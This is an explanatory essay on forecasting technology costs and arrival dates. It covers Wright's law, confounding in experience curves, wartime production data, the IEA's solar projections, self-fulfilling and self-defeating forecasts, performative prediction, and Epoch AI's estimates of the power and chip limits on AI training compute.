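Cumulative output, often called experience, is everything produced so far. Each time it doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), so a larger exponent b means faster improvement. At b = 0.32, for example, the fall is 20%.

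The main alternative to Wright's law is a trend in time, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Researchers often call this Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips that the industry later used as a schedule. An intervention that raises production makes the technology cheaper sooner under Wright's law but has no effect on cost under a pure time trend.

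Suppose each doubling of output comes with a 20% fall in cost, output doubles every three years, and the technology becomes competitive at a third of today's cost:

doublings needed = log(1/3) ÷ log(0.8) = 4.92

time needed = 4.92 × 3 = 14.8 years

Cumulative output must grow about 30-fold. Now a government programme makes it double every 18 months instead. If output causes the whole fall in cost, the technology reaches the target in 7.4 years. If output causes none of it, the wait is still 14.8 years. For anything in between:

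time needed = 14.8 ÷ (share due to time + 2 × share due to output)

If half the fall would have happened anyway, the answer is 14.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 9.9 years. The programme then saves about 5 years instead of 7.4.

This programme has to keep output growing at the faster rate the whole time, which is much harder than it may sound. If it doubled annual output only once and growth then continued at the old rate, the technology would take 11.9 years to reach the target, even if output caused the whole fall. A forecaster who hears that a programme will "double production" needs to know whether that means doubling annual output or doubling its growth rate.

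### How well the two laws have predicted costs

Researchers compare the laws by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and checking the result against what happened. Gotway Bailey, Bui and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting Technological Innovation*, did this for 62 technologies and found that forecasts based on production beat those based on time. Part of the reason may be that an industry's revenue is its price multiplied by its sales, so if revenue is rising, the price can't be falling faster than sales are growing. Knowing how fast sales grew then puts a limit on how fast the price could have fallen.

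*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. According to the paper's summary, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the typical error in log cost grew by 2.5% for each year ahead, so doubling the length of the forecast roughly quadruples the error.

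Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the laws on 51 technologies, many of them chemicals. They estimated each law from five year-to-year changes at a time, made every forecast the remaining data allowed, and pooled the errors. Wright's law was only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. It also had the advantage of using the true future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The technologies came from published experience curves, so they may fit Wright's law better than most.

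The two laws perform similarly because output usually grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate, a fixed fall per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. Cumulative output grows particularly steadily because it adds up many years of production, which smooths out booms and slumps.

In the solar panel data used by Lafond and colleagues, for example, cumulative output grew by 0.318 a year in logarithms (about 37%), and b was 0.380, which means the price fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative output. Multiplying 0.318 by 0.380 gives 0.121, which matches the average yearly fall in the log of the price (about 11% a year). A forecaster could have used either law and reached almost the same price.

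For a forecast of business as usual, Lafond and colleagues therefore consider a time trend just as good as Wright's law and more convenient. Wright's law is more useful for predicting the effects of a policy, provided that increasing output causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues also cite research by others on technologies that improved a great deal with little or no production.

Hindcasts also show how wide a forecast should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated a time trend as a steady drift plus random yearly shocks and tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, which assumes that the shocks are independent:

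expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock to the log of cost, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The h comes from future shocks, and the h²/m comes from not knowing the true trend. For solar panels K was 0.153 and there were about 40 yearly changes, which gives these chances that the price has fallen to a third of its starting level:

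| Years ahead | Chance that the price is a third or less |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 15 | 85% |

Even with four decades of data, forecasts of when solar panels will reach a given price are uncertain by many years, partly because solar prices have varied more from year to year than those of most technologies in the data. A forecaster should allow for chance departures from the trend in either direction before concluding that an intervention has changed it.

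Researchers are still finding technologies that seem to follow Wright's law. In July 2026, *From Sputnik to Starship* reported that the cost of launching a kilogram into space had fallen by about 0.34% for each 1% increase in the cumulative payload launched, or roughly 21% per doubling. The law explained 79% of the variation in the log of cost over the whole period and 95% since the turn of the century. Both percentages measure how well a line fits past data, which is an easier test than a hindcast.

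### When falling costs cause rising output

Lower prices lead people to buy more. A technology can therefore follow Wright's law perfectly even if producers learn nothing from production.

Suppose costs fall by 7.2% a year for reasons that have nothing to do with output. Suppose also that every 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1%, and that demand would grow by 17% a year even at a constant price. Sales then grow by 26% a year, so they double every three years, and the cost falls by 20% over the same period, as in the earlier example. But if a government bought more of the technology, the cost would not fall any faster.

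The economist William Nordhaus set out the general problem in 2014, using two equations:

growth in log cost = −a − b × growth in log output

growth in log output = d − e × growth in log cost

Here a is the yearly improvement that would happen anyway, b is the true effect of experience, d is the growth in demand for other reasons, and e measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If output grows exponentially, a researcher who fits Wright's law and ignores a and e will estimate:

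apparent b = (a + b × d) ÷ (d + a × e)

This estimate equals the true b only if a is zero. Otherwise it also reflects the growth of demand and buyers' response to price, both of which a policy might change. Adding a time trend to the analysis doesn't solve this when output grows exponentially, because experience and time then rise together too closely to separate their effects.

### American production in the Second World War

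*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production in the Second World War because output in that period did not depend on price or grow exponentially. The armed forces ordered what they needed to win, and production of many weapons rose steeply, levelled off and then fell.

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September, but output had dropped sharply by the next spring. The hours of labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, even after monthly output dropped. This suggests that the savings depended on the total number of cars Ford had built rather than the monthly rate.

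They assembled three sets of data. The first gave monthly labour hours for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of it from Ford's archives. The second gave costs early and late in the war for 523 products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third gave monthly contract prices for branches of the War Department. They then estimated the effect of experience with and without a separate time trend:

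| Data | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Product costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In all three, experience reduced costs, but an analysis that ignored time overstated its effect. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version published two years later, still concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

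With these shares, doubling the pace of production in the earlier example would bring the technology to its target in 8.9, 10.6 or 10.1 years. But the shares depend on how fast output was growing, so a forecaster shouldn't carry them over directly. If experience had grown half as fast in the wartime contract data, time would have accounted for about 70% of the fall instead of 54%. The separate effects of time and experience are safer to carry over, though they also varied widely between products.

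The estimates are also less certain than they look in the table. Nobody recorded how much experience manufacturers had before the war, so the researchers had to estimate it. The *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (2021) reports that changing all these pre-war figures by a factor of two wouldn't fundamentally alter the contract results. But if the true figures were 20 times lower, the time trend would explain the entire fall in contract prices. The effect of experience also disappears from the contract data when each branch is allowed its own time trend, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original one. The labour results are much more robust to this test.

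It is also unclear what the measure of experience captures. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so their measure may include the effects of research that grew along with production. It may also include the effects of new machinery. They cite earlier work on the Liberty cargo ships, which found that extra equipment accounted for most of the gain in labour productivity.

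The Lucas critique applies to the war as well. The government renegotiated contracts to limit profits, so firms had little immediate reason to cut costs. Commercial producers might therefore respond more strongly to extra demand. But wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in enormous numbers, while a young technology changes its design often. Faster learning in weapons factories also doesn't mean that industry as a whole became more efficient. Field (2023) calculates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that manufacturing's output for a given amount of labour and capital fell by 1.4% a year over that period.

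The study suggests that extra production probably makes many technologies cheaper, but that a forecaster who attributes all of a past fall in cost to production will overestimate how much a subsidy would lower costs.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency publishes long-term scenarios each year in its World Energy Outlook. The 2009 edition projected about 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030, up from about 23 gigawatts in 2009. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023. Later editions started from a higher level but often showed yearly installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations kept growing.

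The 2009 projection implied growth of about 12% a year, compared with the 37% a year in the long-run data on solar panels. Extending the 37% from 2009 would have given about 210 gigawatts in 2016, when the true figure was about 300, and about 2,000 in 2023. The simple trend was too low and then too high, but much closer than the projection both times. (The long-run data may include a few years after 2009, so this isn't a clean hindcast.)

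Subsidies did much to keep solar growing. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Other countries introduced similar schemes, including China in 2011, and Chinese manufacturers expanded greatly. Spain capped its subsidies in 2008 and its installations collapsed the following year, but growth continued worldwide because other governments were increasing their support.

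The IEA replies to its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show what would happen if governments kept to certain policies, such as those already in force or announced. This makes them conditional forecasts, and the condition no longer held when governments introduced new subsidies.

This is a fair defence against the charge that the IEA should have predicted each new law. It is a weaker defence of the assumption that growth would slow so much under existing laws, because the scenarios also depended on the IEA's own judgements about costs and how fast manufacturers could expand. Readers who used the scenarios as a central forecast made the opposite mistake to double counting. Governments had been adding support for years, so the past trend included the effect of new support, which the scenarios left out.

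Wright's law alone wouldn't have corrected the error, because it needs a forecast of output. If panel prices fall 23% with each doubling of capacity, growth from 23 gigawatts to the IEA's projected 244 implies a fall of about 59%, while growth to the 1,400 gigawatts actually built implies a fall of about 79%. Someone who combined the right learning rate with the IEA's projection would still have expected panels to cost about twice as much as the law implies for the actual capacity.

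## When publishing the forecast changes the outcome

Governments and manufacturers can read the IEA's solar scenarios before they decide what to fund or build. Unless a forecast stays private, people who can change the outcome may act on it, so the forecaster also has to predict the effect of publishing it.

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true (a self-fulfilling forecast) or make it fail (a self-defeating one). In the usual example of self-defeat, an economist predicts a wheat glut and a fall in prices, farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes this example from a 1963 article by the philosopher Roger Buck and adds another. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted to protect it, and in 2017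 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered.

### The 1954 theorem

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. He argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). If the forecaster adjusted for the reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

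In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, both answered Morgenstern in 1954. They showed that at least one possible forecast would come true if published, despite people's reactions, as long as the outcome must lie between fixed limits and the reaction function is continuous. The reaction function gives the actual outcome for each forecast that might be published, and continuity means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

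The argument is short when the forecast is a single number. Put the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. If the forecaster publishes 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 1, the outcome can't be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Without any jumps, the two must be equal somewhere along the way:

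R(x) = x for at least one forecast x, where R is the reaction function

A forecast with this property is self-consistent.

More than one forecast may be correct if published. Suppose investors fund a technology only if they expect it within 10 years, and it takes 5 years with their money and 15 without it. If investors believe the published forecast, a forecast of either 5 or 15 years would come true.

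### Reactions to a published arrival date

Now suppose a forecaster publishes the number of years, d, until a technology arrives. Developers hurry when the date looks close and relax when it looks distant, so that:

years to arrival = 4 + 0.5d

Publishing a forecast of 12 years makes the technology arrive after 10. Publishing 10 makes it arrive after 9, publishing 9 makes it arrive after 8.5, and further revisions approach 8. A forecast of 8 years at the start would have been correct, since 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.

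Developers might instead react the opposite way. A distant date could alarm governments into funding the technology, and a close one could make them complacent:

years to arrival = 20 − 1.5d

Publishing 8 still works, because 20 − 12 = 8. But a forecaster who starts at 9 gets 6.5, then 10.25, then 4.6, then 13.1. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. (The rule can only hold near 8, because a forecast of 14 years would make the technology arrive a year before anyone published it.)

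Both rules have the form a + b × d. The self-consistent forecast is a ÷ (1 − b), and repeated revision approaches it only if b lies between −1 and 1. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem establishes that a correct public forecast exists whether or not a forecaster can reach it by correcting one error after another. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they called it a tempting mistake to assume, as Buck had in a 1963 article, that a correct forecast depends on the revisions converging.

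Sometimes no published forecast can come true. Suppose a forecast under 5 years alarms governments into imposing restrictions that delay arrival to 12 years, while any other forecast leads to arrival in 4. A forecast of 4 years would then lead to arrival in 12, and changing the forecast to 12 would bring arrival back to 4. The theorem doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps from 12 years to 4 when the forecast reaches 5.

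The forecaster can still come close. Publishing a forecast of exactly 5 years leads to arrival in 4, an error of one year. More generally, if jumps are the only reason the theorem doesn't apply, some forecast will be off by at most about half the largest jump.

Governments also seldom react this mechanically. Suppose the chance of restrictions falls steadily from 100% for a forecast of 3 years to zero for a forecast of 11. For a forecast of d years between those two, the average time to arrival is 15 − d years, so a forecast of 7.5 years is self-consistent. But the technology will arrive after either 4 years without restrictions or 12 with them. Publishing a 56% chance of 4 years and a 44% chance of 12 would be more informative, provided governments still reacted to the 7.5-year average in the same way.

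Another difficulty is that arrival times have no upper limit, because a technology might never arrive. If developers always finish one year later than the published forecast, no published date can be correct, even though the finish date varies continuously with the forecast. The chance of arrival by 2035 doesn't have this problem, because it always lies between 0 and 100%.

The examples also ignore the time that passes between revisions. Under the 4 + 0.5d rule, if a forecaster publishes 12 and corrects it after 5 years, developers working at a pace that would take 10 years have done half the work. If the rule scales with the remaining work, the self-consistent forecast for the other half is 4 years, and the technology arrives after 9 years in total instead of 8. The correction can't recover the year that developers lost by working more slowly. Restrictions might also remain in force long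 after the forecast that prompted them has changed.

### What the forecaster has to know

To publish 8 at the start, the forecaster would have to know how developers will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. In the 4 + 0.5d case, suppose developers give half the weight to the published forecast and half to their own guess of 12 years. The rule becomes 7 + 0.25d, and the self-consistent forecast rises from 8 to about 9.3. A correct forecast may therefore exist even if the forecaster can never identify it.

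Small errors in a public forecast can also affect the outcome. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by Rothschild of a market in which farmers decide what to plant before they know the price. The price swung less and less until it settled if the market was stable and the forecast was exactly right, but it never reached equilibrium if the forecast was even slightly wrong.

A forecaster who sees several outcomes can sometimes work out the reaction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies computer models that developers repeatedly train on data influenced by the models' own predictions. When the influence is linear and stays the same, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure it. In the 20 − 1.5d case, the first three forecasts were 9, 6.5 and 10.25:

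slope = (10.25 − 6.5) ÷ (6.5 − 9) = −1.5

constant = 6.5 + (1.5 × 9) = 20

self-consistent forecast = 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8

The forecaster can then go straight to 8, although further ordinary revisions would have moved the forecast away from it. A forecaster who revises more cautiously, moving only halfway towards each outcome, also approaches 8 here, going from 9 to 7.75, then 8.06, then 7.98.

Neither method is reliable if the reaction changes. For example, a government that ignored the last forecast may take the next one seriously after an election or an accident. Hardt shows that the calculation from successive rounds no longer isolates the strength of the reaction when both the reaction and the surrounding conditions can drift.

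### Objections to the theorem

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the 1954 work to a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Even if that economy was otherwise well behaved, there might be no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast used only a very narrow class of data. A forecaster therefore can't assume the theorem's conditions hold just because people are behaving normally. The result is about markets rather than new technologies, so it doesn't show how often timeline forecasts would fail.

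Harel's objections concern the reactions themselves, which fall into three kinds:

| Kind of reaction | Can the forecaster predict it? | Are people trying to make the forecast fail? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | No | Farmers plant less wheat |
| Strong | No | No | An engineer invents a way to stop an asteroid |
| Vicious | Sometimes | Yes | Firms create a shortage to discredit an official forecast |

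Even if people react only weakly to a forecast, a correct forecast may be impossible because the outcome isn't continuous. In a town with 10 voters and two candidates, a candidate can get 60% or 70% of the vote, but not 62.4%. Voters also see rounded poll figures, so their reactions change in steps. Similarly, shops charge $39.99 because they think many customers will refuse to pay $40.

These examples show that an exactly correct forecast doesn't always exist, but most of the jumps are small. One vote hardly matters among millions, and few people would complain about a technology forecast that was off by a month. Laws and budgets can cause much larger jumps, for instance if a government has promised to act once the technology is expected within a certain number of years.

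Strong reactions are a more serious problem for technology forecasts. In Harel's example, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days, and correctly judges that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer then invents a technology that can. Nobody could have foreseen the invention from what was known beforehand, so nobody could have written down the reaction function. Harel concludes that a true public prediction is never possible in such cases.

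Developers often respond to an obstacle by inventing something, as chipmakers did when experts kept announcing the limits of optical lithography. But Harel's conclusion applies to forecasts that state exactly what will happen. The physicist could instead announce a 90% chance of impact and leave 10% for a solution nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters can likewise leave some probability for paths they haven't named.

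Publishing a forecast makes it even harder to judge how much probability to leave for a solution. Harel accepts that people also invent things without a forecast to prompt them, but argues that a forecast can trigger inventions that were otherwise very unlikely. The physicist should therefore give a higher chance of a solution in a public forecast than in a private one, because engineers will start working on the problem in response to the announcement.

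People who want a forecast to fail and can control the outcome can wait for the forecaster to commit and then do something else. Grunberg and Modigliani recognised this possibility and compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first, but they didn't think it was important in practice. Harel disagrees and suggests that firms facing a price cap may deliberately create shortages so that the government concludes the cap was too low and raises it. Shortages often follow price caps, as they have in Hungary, but there are other explanations for them. Harel acknowledges that deliberate shortages would be hard to prove because the firms would hide what they were doing.

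A developer usually has less control over an arrival date than a seller has over supply. A company that could finish in 8 years can make an 8-year forecast wrong by taking 9, but it can't choose to finish in 2. Delay also loses it sales and may let a rival finish first. Developers therefore seem fairly unlikely to make arrival forecasts wrong on purpose, except where one developer has no competitors.

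### Accurate forecasts can be uninformative

Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name performative prediction. A video site, for example, predicts which videos a visitor will like and displays them prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. A traffic service that reports an empty road may fill it with drivers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others, which defined two ways for a prediction to be good.

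Write E(f, g) for the average error of forecast f in the world that results from publishing forecast g. Then:

f is stable if E(f, f) ≤ E(h, f) for every alternative h

f is optimal if E(f, f) ≤ E(h, h) for every alternative h

A forecast is stable if no other forecast better fits the events that follow its publication. A forecaster who checks it against those events will therefore find no reason to change it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. A forecast is optimal if no other forecast would have had a smaller error if it had been published instead. This is much harder to check, because the forecaster sees only what happens after publishing the chosen forecast.

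The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Its condition is:

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β how much changes in the data affect the slope of the error. In each round, the distance from the stable model shrinks to at most εβ ÷ γ times its previous value. The condition has much the same purpose as requiring a slope between −1 and 1 in the arrival-date examples.

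Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed the requirement that reactions be continuous. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can find nearly calibrated forecasts however people react, as long as outcomes are bounded and the forecaster can observe many of them. An algorithm first makes a long series of forecasts, correcting itself as the outcomes come in. For each new case, the forecaster then randomly picks one of the rules the algorithm used.

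Random choice is necessary because a single number may not work. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published chance if the published chance is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%, so no published number is correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly above 50% will be right on average, because the event then happens half the time.

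Such forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated but almost uninformative, because they barely change between cases in which the event happens and cases in which it doesn't. Their average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster published 0% every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Publishing 100% every time would give the same error. So in this example, calibration leads to the least accurate forecasts available.

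Publishing 0% does better because it changes the event, which Perdomo calls steering. Steering is awkward when the forecast is about a contested technology. In the example where a forecast under 5 years triggers restrictions, a forecaster who expects arrival in 4 years and cares only about accuracy should publish 5, because it leads to the smallest error. Publishing 5 also prevents restrictions that governments would otherwise impose. Any scoring rule for such forecasts has to deal with that incentive.

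With investors who fund only what they expect within 10 years, published forecasts of 5 and 15 years would both prove accurate, because the first would attract funding and the second would not. The forecaster therefore cannot choose between them on accuracy, even though they lead to very different futures. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and finds that a group of them can make a forecast come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. Whether the forecast comes true then depends mainly on whether people believe the forecaster.

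### A technology that arrives only once

The 1954 argument compares the outcomes that different forecasts would have had, so it applies to a one-time event like the first fusion power plant as much as to next year's wheat price. But the methods for finding a good forecast usually depend on repeated attempts. A forecaster who publishes 12 years and sees fusion arrive after 10 can't try a better forecast for the same arrival.

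Calibration also means little for one event. If somebody gives fusion a 30% chance by 2040, the outcome won't show whether 30% was right. A forecaster could aim for calibration across many technologies, but large errors might cancel out in the average. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 technologies a 50% chance each. Publishing the forecasts raises the true chance to 80% for half the technologies by encouraging their developers, and lowers it to 20% for the rest by attracting restrictions. About 50 technologies arrive, so the forecasts look well calibrated, but every one was wrong by 30 percentage points.

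It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast changed a technology's arrival. Harel proposes checking whether a theory's predictions were accurate before people believed it and inaccurate afterwards, which would suggest that the theory was self-defeating. An economist can make this comparison for wheat because there is a harvest every year, but a technology's first arrival has no earlier case to compare it with.

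Forecasters can get some evidence of whether a forecast changed the outcome by watching intermediate steps. If investment, hiring and equipment orders rise soon after a prominent forecast, but not in similar fields without one, the forecast probably had some effect. However, the forecaster and the investors may have been reacting to the same good news. A technology that improves in generations provides a better test, because each generation has its own arrival date.

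### Moore's law as a forecast and a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a graph with only a few data points, suggesting that the number of components on a chip would continue to double every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, the forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy, and chips with 30 billion transistors in 2017 still fitted it. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, so the number doubled about every 23 months on average.

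A good fit doesn't show that the forecast caused the growth. As with IBM's disks, the trend was under way before anyone named it. Under Harel's definition, a theory is self-fulfilling only if its predictions were false before people believed them and true afterwards, and the 1965 forecast seems not to qualify. But the definition would exclude a forecast that sustained a trend that would otherwise have slowed, which is a more plausible account of what Moore's law did.

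A shared forecast could have helped because no chipmaker can produce a new generation of chips alone. It needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software, mostly from other companies. A supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to, while one that is two years late delays everyone else. If the companies all expect the same date, they can prepare for it.

The American semiconductor industry began publishing a national technology roadmap in the early 1990s, and it became international at the end of the decade. Each edition listed what future generations of chips would require and when, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. Developers could therefore see from the forecast where the bottlenecks were.

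Companies then tried to beat its dates. Successive editions moved the 0.13-micron generation forward:

| Roadmap edition | Date given for the 0.13-micron generation |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

A chipmaker that only met the roadmap's dates could expect to be level with its rivals, so it had a reason to aim earlier. If every company aims to finish a year before the published date and succeeds, the roadmap will always be a year too late. A published date stays accurate only if it is the earliest that any company can manage. The roadmap therefore partly undermined its own schedule, even while it helped to fulfil the broader forecast that chips would keep improving.

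Competition would have pushed companies to move faster without any roadmap, so the table doesn't measure how much time the roadmap saved. A paper in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) links a faster fall in the price of advanced chips to changes in the mid-1990s. It concludes that the institutions that made the technical progress possible had radically changed how the industry organised its research. The paper nevertheless predicted that the faster fall in prices would not last.

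*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues instead that Moore designed the law as a management tool to drive innovation, sell his companies' chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to it only if suppliers developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps.

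In this account, Moore's law was closer to a company's plan than to a prediction that influenced people. This matters to anyone who hopes to speed up a technology by publishing an optimistic date, because Moore had factories, engineers and a large budget to make his forecast come true. An outside analyst with the same graph might have had little effect. But both explanations can be true, because Intel's plan also depended on suppliers believing that the next generation would come on time.

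It is also unclear how accurate Moore's law was. Mollick (2006) notes that companies turned predictions based on the law into production goals, but thinks the praise for it is odd given its actual performance. People have used the name for growth in components, memory and computing power in general, which makes it easy to find some version that came true. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses it more narrowly for the falling cost of making circuits with one manufacturing technology, and says Moore correctly predicted some features of how that technology would develop.

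The last international roadmap came out in 2016. By then only four companies still made the most advanced logic chips, far fewer than in the 1990s, and they had less need for a public schedule to coordinate hundreds of firms. New generations had also become harder and more expensive to develop. The end of the roadmap therefore doesn't show whether progress slowed because people stopped believing in the forecast, or the other way around.

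### Which forecasts fulfil themselves

Barnett, Starbuck and Pant (2003), in *Which dreams come true*, used Moore's law to suggest when a forecast is likely to fulfil itself. They expected this to happen more often where a few firms dominate an industry and where firms have more control over the thing being forecast. They tested this on 3,142 forecasts about American manufacturing industries in the 1970s and found that forecasts tended to be more accurate in both situations.

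Their result fits the theory, but accuracy alone doesn't prove that anyone acted on a forecast. An industry with four large firms may be easier to predict because a forecaster has only four sets of plans to study. Quantities that firms control may also change more smoothly than those they don't. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare industries in which firms knew about the forecasts with similar ones in which they didn't.

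The finding about control suggests that public forecasts will influence some arrival dates much more than others. Developers can decide how much to spend, how many people to hire and when to open a factory. If those are the bottlenecks, a forecast that everyone believes may well cause the technology to arrive on the predicted date. Developers have less control over whether a vaccine will protect people or a new material will work.

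Even a dominant firm working on its own established technology can miss its forecast. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre chips around 2016. It had decades of experience, a large budget and strong reasons to keep to Moore's law, but manufacturing problems kept the chips from shipping in volume until 2019.

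## How AI timeline forecasts treat compute, investment and pauses

Money can ease AI developers' main bottleneck, computing power (usually called compute), more directly than it could fix Intel's manufacturing problems. Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, and a rich company can buy more chips, build more data centres and pay for more electricity. Many forecasts of AI progress therefore depend on a forecast of compute. They also depend on how much companies will invest and whether anybody will make them slow down.

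### The limits Epoch AI saw in 2024

By 2024, developers had been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether they could keep this up until the end of the decade. On trend, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

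| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, spread across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

(Latency is the time each step of a calculation spends waiting for the one before it, which adding chips can't remove.)

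Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, developers to double efficiency again by using less precise numbers, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were using about 20 gigawatts at the time of the forecast.

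Epoch AI's estimates already included many of the likely responses by developers and suppliers. They counted the expansion that chipmakers and electricity companies had planned, and assumed that developers would spread training over several sites. A forecaster who relied on these figures would have had reason to expect faster progress only after news of factories or power stations beyond those plans. Epoch AI thought developers could get much more power within three to five years of deciding to pay for it. It also thought the power infrastructure for a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips has good reason to pay for the power too.

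Even with unlimited power, the supply of chips would have limited the size of training runs. Epoch AI's central estimate was that there would be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 operations, 4.5 times the size of the run expected in 2030 if the trend continued. If runs grew fourfold a year, developers would use up that margin in about 13 months.

In April 2025, Epoch AI still expected power to be the main difficulty. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes Epoch AI's projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money.

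### Power and chips in 2026

Developers responded by building quickly. According to *AI scaling*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Each record-breaking site needed its own electricity, so developers must have found a lot of it. Chip supply grew too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, partly by moving to more powerful chips.

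In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that customers' use of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. That shows a shortage of compute, but not whether power or chips caused it. The computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the largest sites. Chip production may therefore be holding developers back at least as much as power is, though chip sales would also grow slowly if buyers didn't have enough power to run more chips.

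Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share would grow 1.6-fold a year and reach 100% in 2028. Other companies want chips too, so the three developers' compute growth will have to slow before then unless chip production speeds up.

Governments are also tightening the supply of chips for some developers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report from The Verge that Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules to keep computing power from China, and one from Bloomberg that chips banned from export to China had turned up in at least two data centres there. A forecaster has to allow for people getting around the restriction,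 as with the uranium that the Combined Development Trust bought up. The rules affect the forecast for Chinese developers much more than the forecast for whichever developer gets there first.

### From compute to time horizons

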